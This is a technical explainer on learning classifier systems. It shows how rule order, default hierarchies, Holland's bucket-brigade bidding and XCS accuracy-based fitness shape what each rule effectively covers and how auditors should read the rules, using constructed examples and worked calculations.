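# Interpreting ordered rule lists and default hierarchies in learning classifier systems

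## How the order of rules changes what each rule covers

A learning classifier system is a machine-learning method that finds if-then rules by evolutionary search and scores them on data or on reward. The finished model is a collection of these rules. The field calls each rule a classifier, which can confuse newcomers because elsewhere in machine learning a classifier is the whole model. In *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, Bull (2014) traces the idea to John Holland, better known for the genetic algorithm, who proposed it in 1976 and presented a first working system with Judith Reitman in 1978.

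Learning classifier systems are appealing largely because people can read their rules. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) considers such systems as advisers to machine operators in a plastics plant. It accepts that they are generally readable but describes things that make them less so, above all having too many rules and having conditions in a form that people find hard to follow. In many of these models, reading a rule by itself is also misleading, because the rule applies only to cases that no other rule has already decided.

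### Conditions and the evolutionary loop

In the oldest and simplest notation, a case is a string of binary digits, one for each input. A rule's condition is a string of the same length made up of 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit. In Bull's example, the condition 1#1 matches both 111 and 101. Its specificity, the share of positions fixed at 0 or 1, is two thirds. The rule's conclusion is a class in a classification task and an action in a control task. Later systems also handle measured quantities, using an interval for each input instead of a single character. A case still either satisfies a condition or doesn't, except in fuzzy systems, which allow partial matches.

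In the evolutionary loop, the system scores its rules by trying them on cases, then selects parents, favouring high scores, and recombines them. With one-point crossover, the parents 1#1 and 00#, cut after the first character, produce 10# and 0#1. Mutation changes occasional characters, so 10# might become 1##. The offspring enter the population, usually replacing weak members, and scoring begins again. Crossover and mutation don't ensure that a new rule makes sense. The system removes bad rules only by their scores, so a great deal depends on what the scores measure.

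Learning classifier systems can score single rules or whole rule sets. In a Michigan-style system, each rule in the population has its own score, and all the rules together form the model. *Fuzzy-UCS Revisited* (2025) describes the aim of this style as a set of accurate and general rules, and names XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995, as its most prominent member. In a Pittsburgh-style system, each member of the population is a complete rule set, and the search scores, selects and recombines whole sets. According to Heider and colleagues, Pittsburgh-style systems keep their models small by giving smaller sets better scores, while Michigan-style systems merge redundant rules and thin out the population.

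A Michigan-style model looks more convenient to audit because each rule has its own quality figure. A Pittsburgh-style score applies to the whole rule set and gives no direct information about any one rule. Even a single rule's figure is ambiguous, though, unless the auditor knows whether it was calculated from every case the rule matched or only from the cases it decided.

### Decision lists, decision sets and default hierarchies

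Researchers outside the evolutionary tradition have studied this ambiguity more closely, mostly in ordered rules. The form goes back to Rivest's *Learning Decision Lists* (1987). A decision list, or rule list, is a sequence of pairs (f₁, v₁), (f₂, v₂), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ). Each f is a conjunction of conditions on yes-or-no attributes, each v is 0 or 1, and the last f is "true". The output for a case x is the v paired with the first f that x satisfies. The last pair is the default rule, which every case satisfies, so the list always gives an output.

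Rivest described a decision list both as a long chain of "if … then … else if" and as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come early in the list and the broad patterns come late. He was studying what an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, and he proved that lists with at most k conditions per item can represent everything that decision trees of depth k can, and more. These lists can also represent more than either standard form of logical formula, an "or" of short "and"s or an "and" of short "or"s. Rivest's proof of this last result contained a wrong step. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, gave a counterexample to that step and proved a stronger theorem that implies Rivest's result.

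Ordering rules can reduce the number needed. Suppose that cases beginning with 1 belong to class 0, except for 1111, which belongs to class 1. An ordered list needs two rules. The first assigns 1111 to class 1, and the second assigns 1### to class 0. If the rules are unordered and overlapping rules must agree, three rules (10##, 1#0# and 1##0) must replace the second, because no single string over 0, 1 and # can express that at least one of the last three digits is 0. An exception with more digits requires more rules.

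The rules in a decision set have no order. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) treat each rule as a classifier that assigns its label independently of the others, and conclude that each rule must therefore be accurate on its own. Their formal definition also includes a default label for cases that satisfy no rule and a tie-breaking function for cases that satisfy several.

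A default hierarchy, the form of rule ordering closest to the origins of learning classifier systems, combines general rules that are sometimes wrong with more specific rules that override them in those cases. Like Rivest's decision lists, it has a general pattern with exceptions, but the rules are not written in a sequence. In Holland's systems, the rules bid against each other, and a specific rule could outbid a general one. If the precedence were fixed, the hierarchy could be written as a decision list. While the system is still learning, though, the bids change, and the precedence can change with them.

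### Match coverage and effective coverage

Two sets of cases belong to every rule in an ordered list. The match coverage Mₖ of the k-th rule contains all cases that satisfy the rule's own conditions. Its effective coverage Eₖ contains the cases that the rule actually decides, which are those left over from the rules before it:

Eₖ = Mₖ \ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ Mₖ₋₁)

For the first rule, the two sets are the same. For a default rule, they usually differ greatly because its match coverage includes every case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) define the same relation logically in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, where a condition captures a case "in the context of" a list if the case satisfies that condition and fails every earlier one. Effective coverages therefore never overlap, even when match coverages do. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable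 Models* (2023) describes the rules of a list as partitioning the examples, because exactly one rule captures each.

The printed text of a rule describes Mₖ, and the reader has to work out Eₖ. Lakkaraju and colleagues do this for a list that assigns diagnoses to patients. As printed, its third rule predicts diabetes for patients whose body mass index and age are both above certain values. Because of the rules before it, the third rule also requires that the patient is not a smoker of at least 50 with a respiratory illness, and that the patient is not at risk of depression. Neither exclusion has any obvious bearing on diabetes, and each later rule in the list has more exclusions of this kind.

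Reordering rules can change which rule covers a case without changing the prediction. The prediction can change only if overlapping rules disagree. Angelino and colleagues give a list that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, then yes for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then yes for anyone with more than three, and otherwise no. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences satisfies both the first and third rules. Swapping those rules would move him from the first rule's effective coverage to the third's, but the prediction would stay the same because both rules predict yes.

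### A constructed example

A rule's accuracy can be measured over either kind of coverage. Its stand-alone accuracy is the share of its match coverage on which its conclusion is right. Its accuracy in place is the same share measured over its effective coverage.

In this constructed example, a decision list of three rules classifies 1,000 cases described by two attributes, A and B, into two classes, 0 and 1. Of the 50 cases with both A and B, 45 belong to class 1. Of the 150 with A but not B, 135 belong to class 0. Of the 800 without A, 720 belong to class 1.

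| Rule | Cases matched | Stand-alone accuracy | Cases decided | Accuracy in place | Whole list without this rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If A and B, then 1 | 50 | 90% | 50 | 90% | 86% |
| 2. If A, then 0 | 200 | 70% | 150 | 90% | 78% |
| 3. Otherwise 1 | 1,000 | 78% | 800 | 90% | 800 cases get no answer |

The whole list classifies 45 + 135 + 720 = 900 cases correctly, or 90%, and each rule is right on 90% of the cases it classifies. Rule 2 looks much worse alone. It matches 200 cases and misclassifies 60 of them, but in the ordered list, rule 1 has already classified 45 of those 60 correctly. Rule 3's accuracy drops to 78% when it is applied to every case, because it then misclassifies the 135 cases that rule 2 would have correctly assigned to class 0.

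If rules 1 and 2 are swapped, the rule "if A, then 0" comes first and decides all 200 cases with A, getting 140 right. These include every case with both A and B, so the rule "if A and B, then 1" can never fire. It is now a shadowed rule, meaning that earlier rules match every case it matches. The list's accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, the same as if the shadowed rule had been deleted. The shadowed rule's wording and its stand-alone accuracy of 90% are unchanged, so an auditor who checked the rules one at a time against the data would see no difference between the two lists.

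Segal and Etzioni (1994), in *Learning Decision Lists Using Homogeneous Rules*, describe the rule overlap problem, in which an algorithm may learn rules in isolation but can evaluate them only together. They imagine two rules that each match half of the examples and are each 80% accurate. If the rules do not overlap, the list made from them covers every example with 80% accuracy. If they overlap on 40% of the examples, the accuracy can drop to 67%. This figure can be reconstructed with 100 examples. The first rule decides 50 and gets 40 right, which leaves only 10 for the second rule. If the second rule gets all 10 wrong, the list is right on 40 of the 60 examples it covers. If it gets all 10 right, the list is right on 50 of 60, or 83%, so the rules' stand-alone accuracies are not enough to determine the accuracy of the list.

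Their remedy is to admit only homogeneous rules, meaning rules whose accuracy stays the same when one adds any further condition. Such a rule has the same accuracy wherever it stands. Rule 2 in the constructed example fails the test badly, since its accuracy is 10% among cases with B and 90% among cases without. Segal and Etzioni prove that every decision list has an equivalent list made only of homogeneous rules. The proof splits an offending rule in two on some further condition, and splits again if necessary, so the price is a potentially much longer model. (In practice their program searches for the most accurate homogeneous rules directly and does not split existing ones.)

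This program did about as well as C4, a standard decision-tree learner, on many of the test problems. It did much better on one artificial problem (100% against 80.6%) and worse on data about types of glass (62.0% against 69.2%). The comparison shows that rules which keep their accuracy in any position can make a competitive model, but it does not isolate the effect of homogeneity, because the two programs also differ in how they search. The default rule at the end of the list is an exception, because its accuracy depends on which cases the other rules don't cover.

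The constructed example has a neater solution. The list "if A and not B, then 0; otherwise 1" gives the same answer as the three-rule list in every case, and its only conditional rule is 90% accurate both alone and in the list. Moving the exception into the condition adds no rules here because the exception consists of a single attribute. With the exception 1111 from earlier, the same change would turn one rule into three.

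### Unordered rules that overlap

Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, argue that dropping the order does not remove the dependence for most existing methods. They use rules that predict flight delays. One gives a probability of 0.72 for flights in winter snow, and another gives 0.35 for flights that leave a large hub airport between 17:00 and 21:00. A flight that leaves such an airport at 18:30 on 20 December, in snowfall, satisfies both rules.

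In a decision list with the snow rule first, the evening rule has the unstated condition "and not in winter snow". In a so-called unordered set, overlapping rules are usually ranked by a measure such as accuracy, and the highest-ranked one decides. The evening rule then has the unstated condition "unless a higher-ranked overlapping rule applies". Yang and van Leeuwen consider this harder to trace than the dependence in a list, because a reader of the printed set sees neither the ranking nor the overlaps. That seems right for a set whose rules overlap a lot, but how much it matters in practice depends on the learning method. Lakkaraju and colleagues break ties this way, using a score that combines precision and recall, but their method also penalises overlap during learning. On their data sets, the tie-breaker or the default label was used for 14% to 22% of cases, so for the large majority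 exactly one rule applied and the unstated condition had no effect.

Conflicts between rules can also be settled without ranking them. In *Rule Induction with CN2*, Clark and Boswell extended CN2, which originally produced ordered lists, to produce unordered rules as well. When several of those rules match a case, the program combines their class probabilities in a weighted average. No rule overrides another, but the answer can't be attributed to any single rule. Other methods avoid conflict by learning rules for only one class and assigning every unmatched case to the other. A positive answer can then be explained by citing a rule that matched, but the only explanation for a negative answer is that none did.

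Yang and van Leeuwen interpret the overlap differently. For the December flight, their model uses the frequency of delays among all flights that satisfy the snow rule or the evening rule. Each rule keeps its printed condition and probability, but readers cannot calculate the flight's probability from 0.72 and 0.35 without going back to the data. To address this, the learning procedure favours rule sets in which overlapping rules roughly agree, and where they do, any of the matching rules is a fair account of the prediction.

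Gaps in coverage also make rules depend on each other. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) notes that the rules of a decision set may leave some possible cases unmatched. A model that must always answer needs a default rule for these cases, and the default applies exactly where the other rules do not. Yang and van Leeuwen's earlier paper, *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022), acknowledges that even truly unordered sets keep this one dependent rule. Dependence between rules can therefore come from how a model handles overlaps and gaps as well as from rule order.

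### What "correct" can mean for a single rule

Someone who asks whether a rule is correct may mean any of three questions, and each has a different answer in the constructed example.

A rule's accuracy in place is how often it is right when it fires, and all three rules score 90%. Many programs that learn rule lists use this measure as they build the list. The ordered version of CN2, for instance, removes the examples that a new rule matches before it looks for the next one, so it judges each later rule only on the examples that remain. One drawback, which Segal and Etzioni point out, is that later rules are based on fewer and fewer examples. The figure also applies to only one ordering of the list, as swapping rules 1 and 2 shows.

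**What changes if the rule is removed?** Deleting rule 1 costs the list 4 percentage points and deleting rule 2 costs 12, although both are 90% accurate in place. Some learning methods value rules in roughly this way. Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, describe the objective that Angelino and colleagues' algorithm minimises:

error of the list + λ × K

K is the number of rules apart from the default, and λ is a penalty that the user sets. The full list scores better under this objective than the same list without rule 1 only if λ is below 0.04. Removing both rules raises the error by 12 points rather than 16, the sum of their separate effects, because once rule 2 is gone, rule 1 and the default both predict 1, so removing rule 1 changes nothing. The result also depends on which conditions the search may use. If it may use "A and not B", the shorter list has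 the same error with one rule fewer, so it beats the list that contains rules 1 and 2 for any positive λ.

A rule's conditions alone guarantee the model's output only if that output stays the same whatever values the other attributes take. *No silver bullet*, a paper on explaining models that people already regard as interpretable, requires an explanation of a prediction to be a logically correct if-then rule from which no condition can be dropped. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) uses the same idea under the name abductive explanation, which is a set of feature values that suffices for the prediction and has no superfluous member. Rivest's proofs already used a close relative, the prime implicant, which is a conjunction that makes a formula true but no longer does so if any part is removed.

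Rule 2 fails this test because A guarantees the output 0 only when B is absent. Rule 1 passes, since every case with A and B receives the output 1, but B alone is enough to guarantee that output. If a case has both B and A, rule 1 fires and outputs 1, and if it has B without A, the default outputs 1. Rule 1 is the only rule whose coverage a reader can take at face value, because it is at the top of the list, but the reader still needs the rest of the list to see that its condition A is superfluous. The guarantee applies only to the output, which can be wrong. Five of the 50 cases with A and B belong to class 0, and the list outputs 1 for all five.

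## Holland's classifier systems: default hierarchies held together by bidding

In Holland's learning classifier systems, rules bid to act, and each rule's bid depends on how much reward it has earned so far. Holland expected default hierarchies to emerge from this competition. The arithmetic of his scheme works against them in the long run, and researchers who tried it in the late 1980s had trouble getting them to form and last.

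### Why Holland wanted defaults and exceptions

Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, points out that a default that is often wrong is still better than no rule if it is right often enough to survive, and that exceptions can improve it later. Such a default may have conditions of its own, unlike the default rule at the end of a decision list. If an exception makes mistakes too, a more specific rule can correct it. Holland argues that the genetic algorithm would find these layers from general to specific, because it readily produces refinements of rules that are already strong, and that the result would need fewer rules than a model built entirely at the most detailed level.

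Lecture notes from the University of Nevada, Reno show how a default hierarchy reduces the number of rules needed for the multiplexer, a standard test problem. Each case has six binary digits. The last two are an address that selects one of the first four, and the correct output is the selected digit. Without a hierarchy, the task needs eight rules, two for each address. For address 00, ###000 gives 0 and ###100 gives 1. A default hierarchy needs only five, because it keeps the four rules that give 0 and replaces the other four with ######, which matches every case and gives 1.

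The default in this hierarchy matches all 64 possible cases and is right on 32 of them, so its accuracy on its own is 50%. If the four exceptions always take precedence, the default decides only the 32 cases where it is right, so its accuracy within the hierarchy is 100%. Another advantage, according to Bull and Kovacs in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, is that default hierarchies increase the number of rule sets that solve a problem without increasing the number of possible rules the search has to consider.

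### One cycle of bidding and payment

A cycle begins when the system puts a binary description of the current situation on its message list, a small shared memory. It then compares every rule's condition with the messages there. Each rule that matches gets a bid:

bid = β × specificity × strength

Here β is a constant well below 1, for which Holland suggests values such as 1/4 or 1/8. He included specificity on the broad assumption that a rule requiring more information is more likely to be relevant to the current situation. Taken literally, the formula gives a bid of zero to a rule like ######, which fixes no positions. The University of Nevada, Reno notes avoid this by replacing specificity with b₁ + b₂ × specificity, where b₁ and b₂ are constants.

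Descriptions of the scheme differ on how the bids determine the winner. In Holland's 1985 account, the rules with the highest bids act. Bull and Kovacs describe a roulette wheel, in which a rule's chance of winning is proportional to its bid. In the Reno notes, the system adds random noise to the bids before comparing them, but charges the winner its bid without the noise.

The winning rule either sends an action to the environment or posts a message that other rules can match on the next step. The system subtracts the rule's bid from its strength and divides this amount among the rules whose messages it matched. If the environment gives a reward, the system adds it to the strength of the rules responsible. Bull notes that the scheme varied on this point, with all rules active at that moment sharing the reward in Holland's 1985 paper but not in a 1986 paper.

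Holland called this way of passing payment backwards the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. Suppose that rule A posts a message that allows rule B to act, and B's action earns a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its current strength. On the first run, A pays 10 and receives 10 from B, so it stays at 100. B pays 10 and earns 50, so it rises to 140. On the second run, B bids 14, and A ends at 104. If the sequence keeps repeating, B levels off at a strength of 500, where its payment equals the reward, and A follows it to the same level.

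The system doesn't have to remember the whole sequence, since each payment involves only two neighbouring steps. The scheme also weeds out rules that post B's message without bringing about the situation B needs. Such a rule pays its own bid and often gets nothing back, because B can't act. But A's strength depends entirely on what B earns. If someone deleted B, A would gradually lose its strength even though A itself hadn't changed.

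Reward also takes about n repetitions to reach a rule n steps before the end. Holland thought that general rules could speed this up. In his example, a "going home" rule stays active throughout the trip, collects reward at the end, and passes some of it to the rule that started the trip the next time that rule acts. *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* says the bucket brigade may still not reinforce long sequences adequately, and proposes a modular hierarchy of behaviours to keep every chain short.

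The genetic algorithm periodically breeds new rules. Bull and Kovacs describe a version in which a rule's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its strength and its chance of being replaced is often inversely proportional to it. Strength therefore estimates what a rule earns and helps determine both which rule acts and which rules survive.

### Where the strengths settle

Holland's case for default hierarchies rests on the payments rules make when they win. A default pays its bid every time it wins, and gets little or nothing back when it is wrong. An exception that wins those cases spares the default the loss. Holland also assumed that the exception would usually win, because it is more specific and so bids more. The exception does bid more if the two rules have similar strengths, but the payments drive their strengths apart.

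The effect is easiest to see in a task with a single step, where a right action earns R, a wrong one earns nothing, and rules don't pay each other. Let r be the average reward that a rule with specificity s earns when it acts. Each time it acts, its strength S changes on average by

r − βsS

so it stops drifting when βsS = r, which gives

S = r / (βs)

The expression βsS is also the rule's bid, so the bid settles at r and specificity cancels out. A more specific rule gives up a larger fraction of its strength each time it acts, which lowers its settled strength by the same factor that was supposed to raise its bid.

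Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, reaches the same result from an economic model of bidding. The settled bid equals the average return, and the settled strength is that return divided by the product of the bid constant and the specificity. The formula derived in the Reno notes includes a tax on strength and reduces to this one when the tax is zero.

Since r is R multiplied by the share of right answers among the cases a rule decides, the settled bid measures accuracy in place. In a working hierarchy, a default that is always right where it acts earns just as much per action as an exception that is always right. With R = 100 and β = 0.1, a default with specificity 0.1 and an exception with specificity 0.5 end up as follows:

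| Where specificity counts | Default: strength | Default: bid | Exception: strength | Exception: bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the bid and the payment | 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 100 |
| In the bid only | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 50 |

The tie develops gradually. If both rules start with a strength of 1,000, the exception bids 50 and the default 10. After each has acted correctly 100 times, the bids are about 100 and 67, and after 300 times they are about 100 and 96. A hierarchy can therefore look sound early in training but later lose most of the gap between the bids, because the default gains strength by acting correctly. In this idealised calculation the exception always bids slightly more, but small irregularities are enough to reverse the order of the bids.

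An imperfect exception is one such irregularity. Suppose the exception is right on 90% of the cases it matches, and the default is right on 95% of the cases that only it matches. The exception's bid settles at 90, and the default's rises towards 95. Before reaching 95, the default starts to win some of the shared cases, where (with only two possible outputs) it is right just 10% of the time. These mistakes lower its bid. If a fifth of the cases that the default matches are shared, the two bids balance at 90 when the default decides a quarter of the shared cases. The exception is far more accurate on the shared cases, but each bid reflects a rule's average over everything it decides, so the default's accuracy elsewhere raises its bid.

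A random draw makes matters worse. Let q be the share of the default's matches on which it is wrong, and suppose a perfect exception covers exactly those cases. If the default's accuracy in place is a, the bids are aR and R, and the default wins a shared case with probability a/(1 + a). It therefore acts on a share 1 − q + qa/(1 + a) of the cases it matches, and is right on a share 1 − q. Dividing the second by the first must give a, which simplifies to

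a² = 1 − q

With q = 0.25, a is about 0.87, and the exception wins in only 54% of the cases it is meant to correct. The pair is therefore wrong on about 12% of all cases, compared with 25% for the default alone and none if the exception always won.

Variable rewards also keep the bids moving. Smith considers a rule with a strength of 100 and a bid of 10 that receives a reward of 20 half of the time and nothing otherwise, so its bid equals its average reward. After one success, its strength is 110 and its next bid is 11. After one failure, they are 90 and 9. Smith concludes that "steady state" is a misnomer unless the reward is certain, because every outcome moves the bid away from the average. When two rules have nearly equal bids, fluctuations of this size can reverse their order.

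The order in which the search finds the rules also matters. Holland expected the default to come first. Before any exception exists, a default that is right on 75% of its cases settles at a strength of 7,500 and a bid of 75. A new exception that starts with a strength of 1,000 bids 50. If the highest bid always wins, this exception never acts, so it never earns the reward that would raise its bid. It would need a starting strength above 1,500 to outbid the default. Roulette-wheel selection lets it win 40% of the time at first, so randomness helps to build a hierarchy, although it damages a finished one.

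If the payment depends on specificity, the default in the table has five times the strength of the exception, although both are always right. Under the genetic algorithm's breeding scheme, as Bull and Kovacs describe it, the default is then five times as likely to become a parent, and the exception is five times as likely to be replaced. If the exception is lost, the default again acts in cases where it is wrong.

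Leaving specificity out of the payment removes much of the difficulty. Both rules' strengths settle at 1,000, so neither has an advantage in breeding, and the exception's bid stays five times as high as the default's. The exception wins every shared case if the highest bid wins, and about 84% of them under the roulette wheel with q = 0.25. The drawback is that a rule can now win because it is specific, even if it is often wrong. An exception that is right on only 30% of its cases settles at a bid of 15, which still beats the default's 10. Under the original payment rule, its bid would settle at 30 and lose to a default bidding close to 100.

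### What the experiments found

Stewart Wilson tested both parts of the mechanism, the bid competition and the use of specificity in bids and payments, in *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered* (1988), seven years before XCS. He found that specificity should generally not affect the amounts deducted from a rule's strength, as the derivation suggests. He also found that the bid competition neither improved performance nor encouraged default hierarchies. This result is more damaging to Holland's scheme because it concerns the competition as a whole. Default hierarchies did form under a somewhat different algorithm, so the problem seems to be how the standard system runs the competition.

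Wilson warned that he had used a simplified classifier system, and that the results might not accurately reflect the behaviour of the standard one. Both his system and the one-step derivation leave out the standard system's internal messages and chains of payments, so the agreement between his results and the derivation doesn't establish much about the full system.

The University of Nevada, Reno notes report the opposite experience: a simple classifier system performed badly without specificity in its bids, and with it, the system learned a default hierarchy and did better. They give no figures. The tax may explain part of the difference, because it stops specificity from cancelling out completely. With a tax rate t, the settled bid of a rule that acts on every step is

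βsR / (βs + t)

With a tax of 1% of strength per step, the bids in the table are 50 for the default and about 83 for the exception, so the exception's bid is still clearly higher.

That lead depends on how often the rules act, however, because the system taxes every rule on every step, whether or not the rule has earned anything. If the default acts on half of the steps and the exception on one in twenty, the same tax gives the default a bid of about 33 and the exception a bid of 20. Exceptions are usually rarer than the defaults they correct, so a tax can undo a hierarchy as well as support it. The Reno result and Wilson's may both be right in their own settings.

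Rick Riolo's experimental results are consistent with Wilson's. Smith cites Riolo's 1987 work as an empirical demonstration that unstable bids are a serious problem for creating and maintaining default hierarchies. In 1989 Riolo published further experiments, and Wilson and David Goldberg published a critical review of classifier systems. Bull and Kovacs list both among the publications that suggested alternatives to the bucket brigade after researchers discovered difficulties with it. They also cite the review for the broader finding that Holland's full system was complex and rarely behaved as he had envisaged. Later researchers attributed some of the disappointing results to a conflict between the strength of individual rules and the performance of the rule set.

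This conflict is the credit-assignment problem of default hierarchies. An exception is valuable because it prevents mistakes, but its strength depends only on the payoff it receives when it acts. In the multiplexer, the rule ###100, which gives 1, is always right, so its bid settles at R, the same as the bid of ###000, which gives 0 and corrects the default. Without ###000, the five-rule hierarchy would be wrong on eight cases, whereas adding ###100 would change none of its answers, because the default already gives 1 there. The payments don't distinguish the necessary rule from the redundant one, so they create no pressure towards the short rule set that made default hierarchies attractive.

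Holland and Smith disagree about which rules benefit from a default hierarchy. Holland wrote that the hierarchy makes each of its rules more profitable. Smith compares it to commensalism between species, because the general rule gains from the exception while the exception is unaffected. The one-step derivation supports Smith for a single pair, since an exception that is always right settles at a bid of R with or without a default beneath it. In a deeper hierarchy, a rule in the middle can still gain from its own exceptions.

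Robert Smith and Goldberg kept working on default hierarchies after others had moved on. Their 1992 paper, *Reinforcement learning with classifier systems*, examined how default hierarchies form when conventional bid competition resolves conflicts. Bull and Kovacs call a 1991 paper by the same pair the most advanced work on the subject, and say that interest declined in the early 1990s because default hierarchies were so hard to form and keep. Bull finds them absent from modern systems, with one exception.

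*XCS-DH* (2016) avoids dividing credit between a default and its exception by putting two conditions into a single rule, so that the pair can form one unit, and scoring only that unit. XCS itself requires every rule to be accurate, which rules out a default that is often wrong on its own. In preliminary tests on Boolean functions, XCS-DH learned more slowly than XCS and needed a larger population on some problems, but it learned faster on a hard problem that suited the new form. Readers get a score for the pair but no separate scores for the default and the exception.

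### Reading rules when the order is a set of bids

A reader who has only the conditions and conclusions of the rules in one of Holland's systems can work out which rules match a case. To work out which one acts, the reader also needs every matching rule's strength at that moment, the exact bid formula, and the method of choosing a winner. The strengths are easy to misread. In the table, the default has a strength of 10,000 and the exception has 2,000 only because their specificities differ, and the two rules are equally reliable where they act.

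Strength doesn't show how consistent a rule is, either. A rule that receives a reward of 100 half of the time and nothing otherwise has the same average strength as a rule of equal specificity that always receives 50. Holland's first working system favoured consistent rules more strongly, by sharply marking down those that predicted more reward than they received. Bull considers the later switch from predicting reward to accumulating strength perhaps the most significant change between the two systems, because it weakened the pressure for consistent behaviour.

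If the system picks the winner by a random draw, a rule has no fixed effective coverage. In the example with q = 0.25, the exception has a 54% chance of deciding each shared case, so the same input can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. An auditor who runs each test case once would see only one of these answers.

If the highest bid wins, an auditor of a one-step system could freeze the strengths and sort the rules by bid to get a decision list, but the list would describe the system only at that moment. In the five-rule multiplexer hierarchy, a list with all four exceptions above the default is right on all 64 cases, and each exception that falls below the default makes eight of them wrong. If the default outbids all four, the exceptions become shadowed rules and the model always answers 1, which is right on 32 cases. Both lists contain the same five rules. In a system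 with internal messages, freezing the strengths is not enough, because which rules match also depends on the messages that other rules posted on the previous step.

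## XCS: scoring every rule on its own accuracy

Wilson's XCS bases a rule's fitness on how accurately it predicts its payoff, whether large or small, whereas Holland's systems strengthened rules that earned large payoffs. A default rule that is right half of the time has an unpredictable payoff, so it gets almost no fitness in XCS, even if more specific rules would correct all its mistakes. XCS therefore gives up default hierarchies, but its rules are much easier to judge individually.

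The idea was partly a return to Holland and Reitman's 1978 system, which also based a rule's standing on its prediction of reward. Bull traces another part of XCS to Booker's 1982 system, GOFER, which chose parents only from rules that matched the same case. This avoids crossing rules for quite different parts of the problem.

### One learning step

Every rule in XCS has a predicted payoff p, an error ε, a fitness F and a numerosity n, which is the number of its identical copies. In a classification task, the payoff is typically 1,000 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

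When a case arrives, XCS collects all the rules whose conditions match it into a match set. If no rule matches, XCS creates one that does. For each action, it then averages the predicted payoffs of the matching rules that propose it, giving more weight to fitter rules. XCS takes the action with the highest average when exploiting what it has learned, and can choose one at random when exploring.

The matching rules that propose the chosen action form the action set. XCS updates only these rules, using the payoff P:

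ε ← ε + β(|P − p| − ε)

p ← p + β(P − p)

The learning rate β is often 0.2, so each update moves the estimates a fifth of the way towards the latest observation. In multi-step tasks, P includes the discounted value of the highest average payoff on the next step. This replaces the bucket brigade's transfers of strength between rules.

XCS then converts the error into a number κ:

κ = 1 if ε < ε₀, otherwise κ = α(ε/ε₀)^(−ν)

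Here ε₀ is the error below which XCS applies no penalty, α is a constant that lowers κ once the error reaches ε₀, and ν controls how steeply κ falls as the error grows further. A rule's fitness moves towards its own κ × n divided by the sum of κ × n over all rules in the action set.

The genetic algorithm picks parents from the same small group of rules, favouring those with high fitness, but it deletes rules from the whole population. Butz, Lanzi and Wilson explain in *Function Approximation with XCS* that this favours general rules because a rule that matches more cases takes part in more of these selections and so reproduces more often. XCS needs no explicit bonus for generality, and the error threshold limits how general a rule can become.

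### What the formula does to a default

XCS papers call κ the rule's accuracy, but it is not the share of right answers. Suppose a rule is right on a share a of the cases it matches. Its predicted payoff settles around 1,000a, and its average error around

a × 1,000(1 − a) + (1 − a) × 1,000a = 2,000a(1 − a)

With ε₀ = 10, α = 0.1 and ν = 5, this gives the following values:

| Right answers among matched cases | Predicted payoff | Error | κ |
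|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 70% | 700 | 420 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 90% | 900 | 180 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 99% | 990 | 19.8 | 0.0033 |
| 99.5% | 995 | 9.95 | 1 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The multiplexer hierarchy's default rule, ######, which always gives 1, is in the first row. When the address is 00 and the selected digit is 1, it shares the action set with ###100, which is always right. If XCS holds one copy of each, the default's share of the fitness is about three parts in ten billion. XCS therefore needs the eight accurate rules, whereas the default hierarchy would need only five rules.

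The default gets this low score because random exploration tries the action 1 even in cases where an exception would have given 0, so its error is measured over every case it matches. If XCS updated its rules only while taking the action that looked best, a default with a full set of exceptions could look accurate, because it would act mostly where it was right. Its predicted payoff would then rise to the same 1,000 as the exceptions', and XCS would have no reliable way to choose between them, a tie similar to the one between bids in Holland's system.

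*Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins* (Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown, 2011) traces three versions of the XCS accuracy formula. Wilson first tried a step function, which gave every rule with error above the threshold the same small value, such as 0.1. He dropped it before publication because it scored a rule that was right half of the time the same as one that was right 90% of the time, which didn't help the search improve bad rules. The 1995 paper used an exponential function, under which κ shrinks by a constant factor for each further ε₀ of error. By mid-1998 Wilson had changed to the power function above. The exclusion of defaults doesn't depend on this change, since under the exponential function with a factor of 0.1, the default's κ is already 10⁻⁴⁹.

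Wilson made the last change for tasks with several steps, where payoffs long before the reward are small and so are the errors in predicting them. With ν = 5, the power function divides κ by 32 when an error above the threshold doubles, however small the error is. Errors below the threshold don't lower κ at all. With a discount factor of 0.71, a reward of 1,000 is worth only about 6 fifteen steps earlier. A rule that matches both situations worth 6 and situations worth nothing then has an error of about 3 and counts as fully accurate with ε₀ = 10. In a control task, an auditor therefore has to compare the threshold with the size of the payoffs before trusting a perfect κ.

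### When an inaccurate rule survives

Because fitness is relative, the only rule that applies in a situation has high fitness there even if it is inaccurate, as Pier Luca Lanzi points out. Its share of the total κ is 100%, however small its κ is. Such rules can reproduce and lower the system's performance. A default rule can therefore survive in XCS until rules with lower errors compete with it.

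The last row of the table gives some of those rules. A rule that is always wrong predicts a payoff of 0, receives 0, and so has a κ of 1. When XCS explores action 1 in a case where the right answer is 0, the default competes with a rule such as ###000 with the conclusion 1, which is reliably wrong. If XCS kept only reliably right rules, the default would be the only rule in these action sets and would keep much of its fitness.

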